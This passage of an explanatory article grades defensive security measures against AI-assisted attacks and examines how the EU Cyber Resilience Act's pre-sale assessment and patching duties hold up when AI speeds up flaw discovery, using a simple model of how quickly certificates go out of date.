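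Most of the benefit of safer languages is in new code. Language models have so far translated only programs of up to a few thousand lines from C into safe Rust. Safer languages also don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. The Cisco flaw of September came from a missing check on who was making a request, which a programmer can forget in any language.

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed measures. A "strong" grade requires a confirmed security benefit in real use, and a "moderate" grade requires a measured result on real software. For both grades, the evidence must not come from a vendor alone. All other measures are graded "weak".

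| Measure | Grade | Main evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | strong | the fall in Android's memory errors | little effect on old code |
| Automatic updates | moderate | half of machines patched in 27 days instead of 41 | updates can break systems |
| Separating components | moderate | fewer reports of bypasses in Chrome | engineering for each component |
| Removing unneeded code | moderate | 50% to 85% less exposed code in tailored Linux kernels | lost features |
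| AI patches with human review | moderate | maintainers accepted 69% of one programme's patches | reviewers' time |
| Isolating unpatchable systems | weak | government advice, no measured result | lost service |
| AI intrusion detection | weak | one vendor reports that 80% of alerts were correct | in another test, AI missed at least 40% of attack alerts |

None of the studies behind these grades tested a measure against attackers who use AI. The exploit tests come closest. Codex mostly failed once researchers added memory protections, and Epoch AI's attacks on Chrome all failed, but neither test isolated the effect of the protections.

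Disconnecting old servers gets a weak grade because nobody has measured how often organizations manage to isolate them fully, or for how long. Disconnecting a server does block remote attacks, so the weak grade is no reason to leave an old one on the internet.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for much of this work. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively using, in stages with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. From 11 December 2027, most products that contain software must also meet the Act's security requirements before they go on sale, and manufacturers must fix flaws and supply updates throughout a declared support period.

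These reports could show when attacks begin more precisely than the KEV catalogue can. But like CISA's deadlines, they depend on someone first noticing an attack. Mayoral-Vilches predicts that the deadlines may prove too slow, and argues that exploitation will stop being a distinct event once automated attacks are constant. PHP2Shell illustrates the difficulty, because a manufacturer would have had to decide which of millions of attempts were real attacks.

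Mayoral-Vilches' main argument is that the assessment before sale can become outdated even if the product stays the same. A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market, and the manufacturer has to repeat the assessment only after a substantial change to the product. If an AI agent can find a hidden flaw a week later for about $100, the product has become easy to attack, but this does not require a new assessment. A more careful assessment before sale would not help, because the change is in what attackers can find.

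A simple model shows how quickly a certificate can go out of date. If people find exploitable flaws in a product at an average rate of *λ* per year, independently of each other, the chance that none has appeared after *t* years is

*e*^(−*λt*)

If an average of one flaw were found in each product every two years, 61% of products would still have no known flaw a year after certification, compared with 14% if AI raised the rate to two a year.

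How long each flaw takes to patch matters more, however. If a product has two flaws a year and each takes 43 days to patch, it has a known, unpatched flaw about 21% of the time, compared with under 2% if each takes three days. The Act's duty to fix flaws "without delay", which continues after the sale, therefore does more for security than the certificate.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks this duty is impossible to meet because exploits now appear before manufacturers can deliver updates. This argument relies on the Zero Day Clock's median time-to-exploit of zero days. But for most exploited flaws, the first evidence of attack comes after the CVE record, so a quick update can still protect many customers. However, the Act can't make every customer install the updates it requires manufacturers to release.

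The alternative in the paper is to have AI agents check and defend products continuously. In a test on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, such an agent contained attacks that fully compromised the same robots when they ran without it. However, Mayoral-Vilches' company builds the agent, and a test on two robots is too little evidence to justify a legal requirement. A regulator could first take the simpler step of measuring how quickly each manufacturer's fixes reach the products in use.
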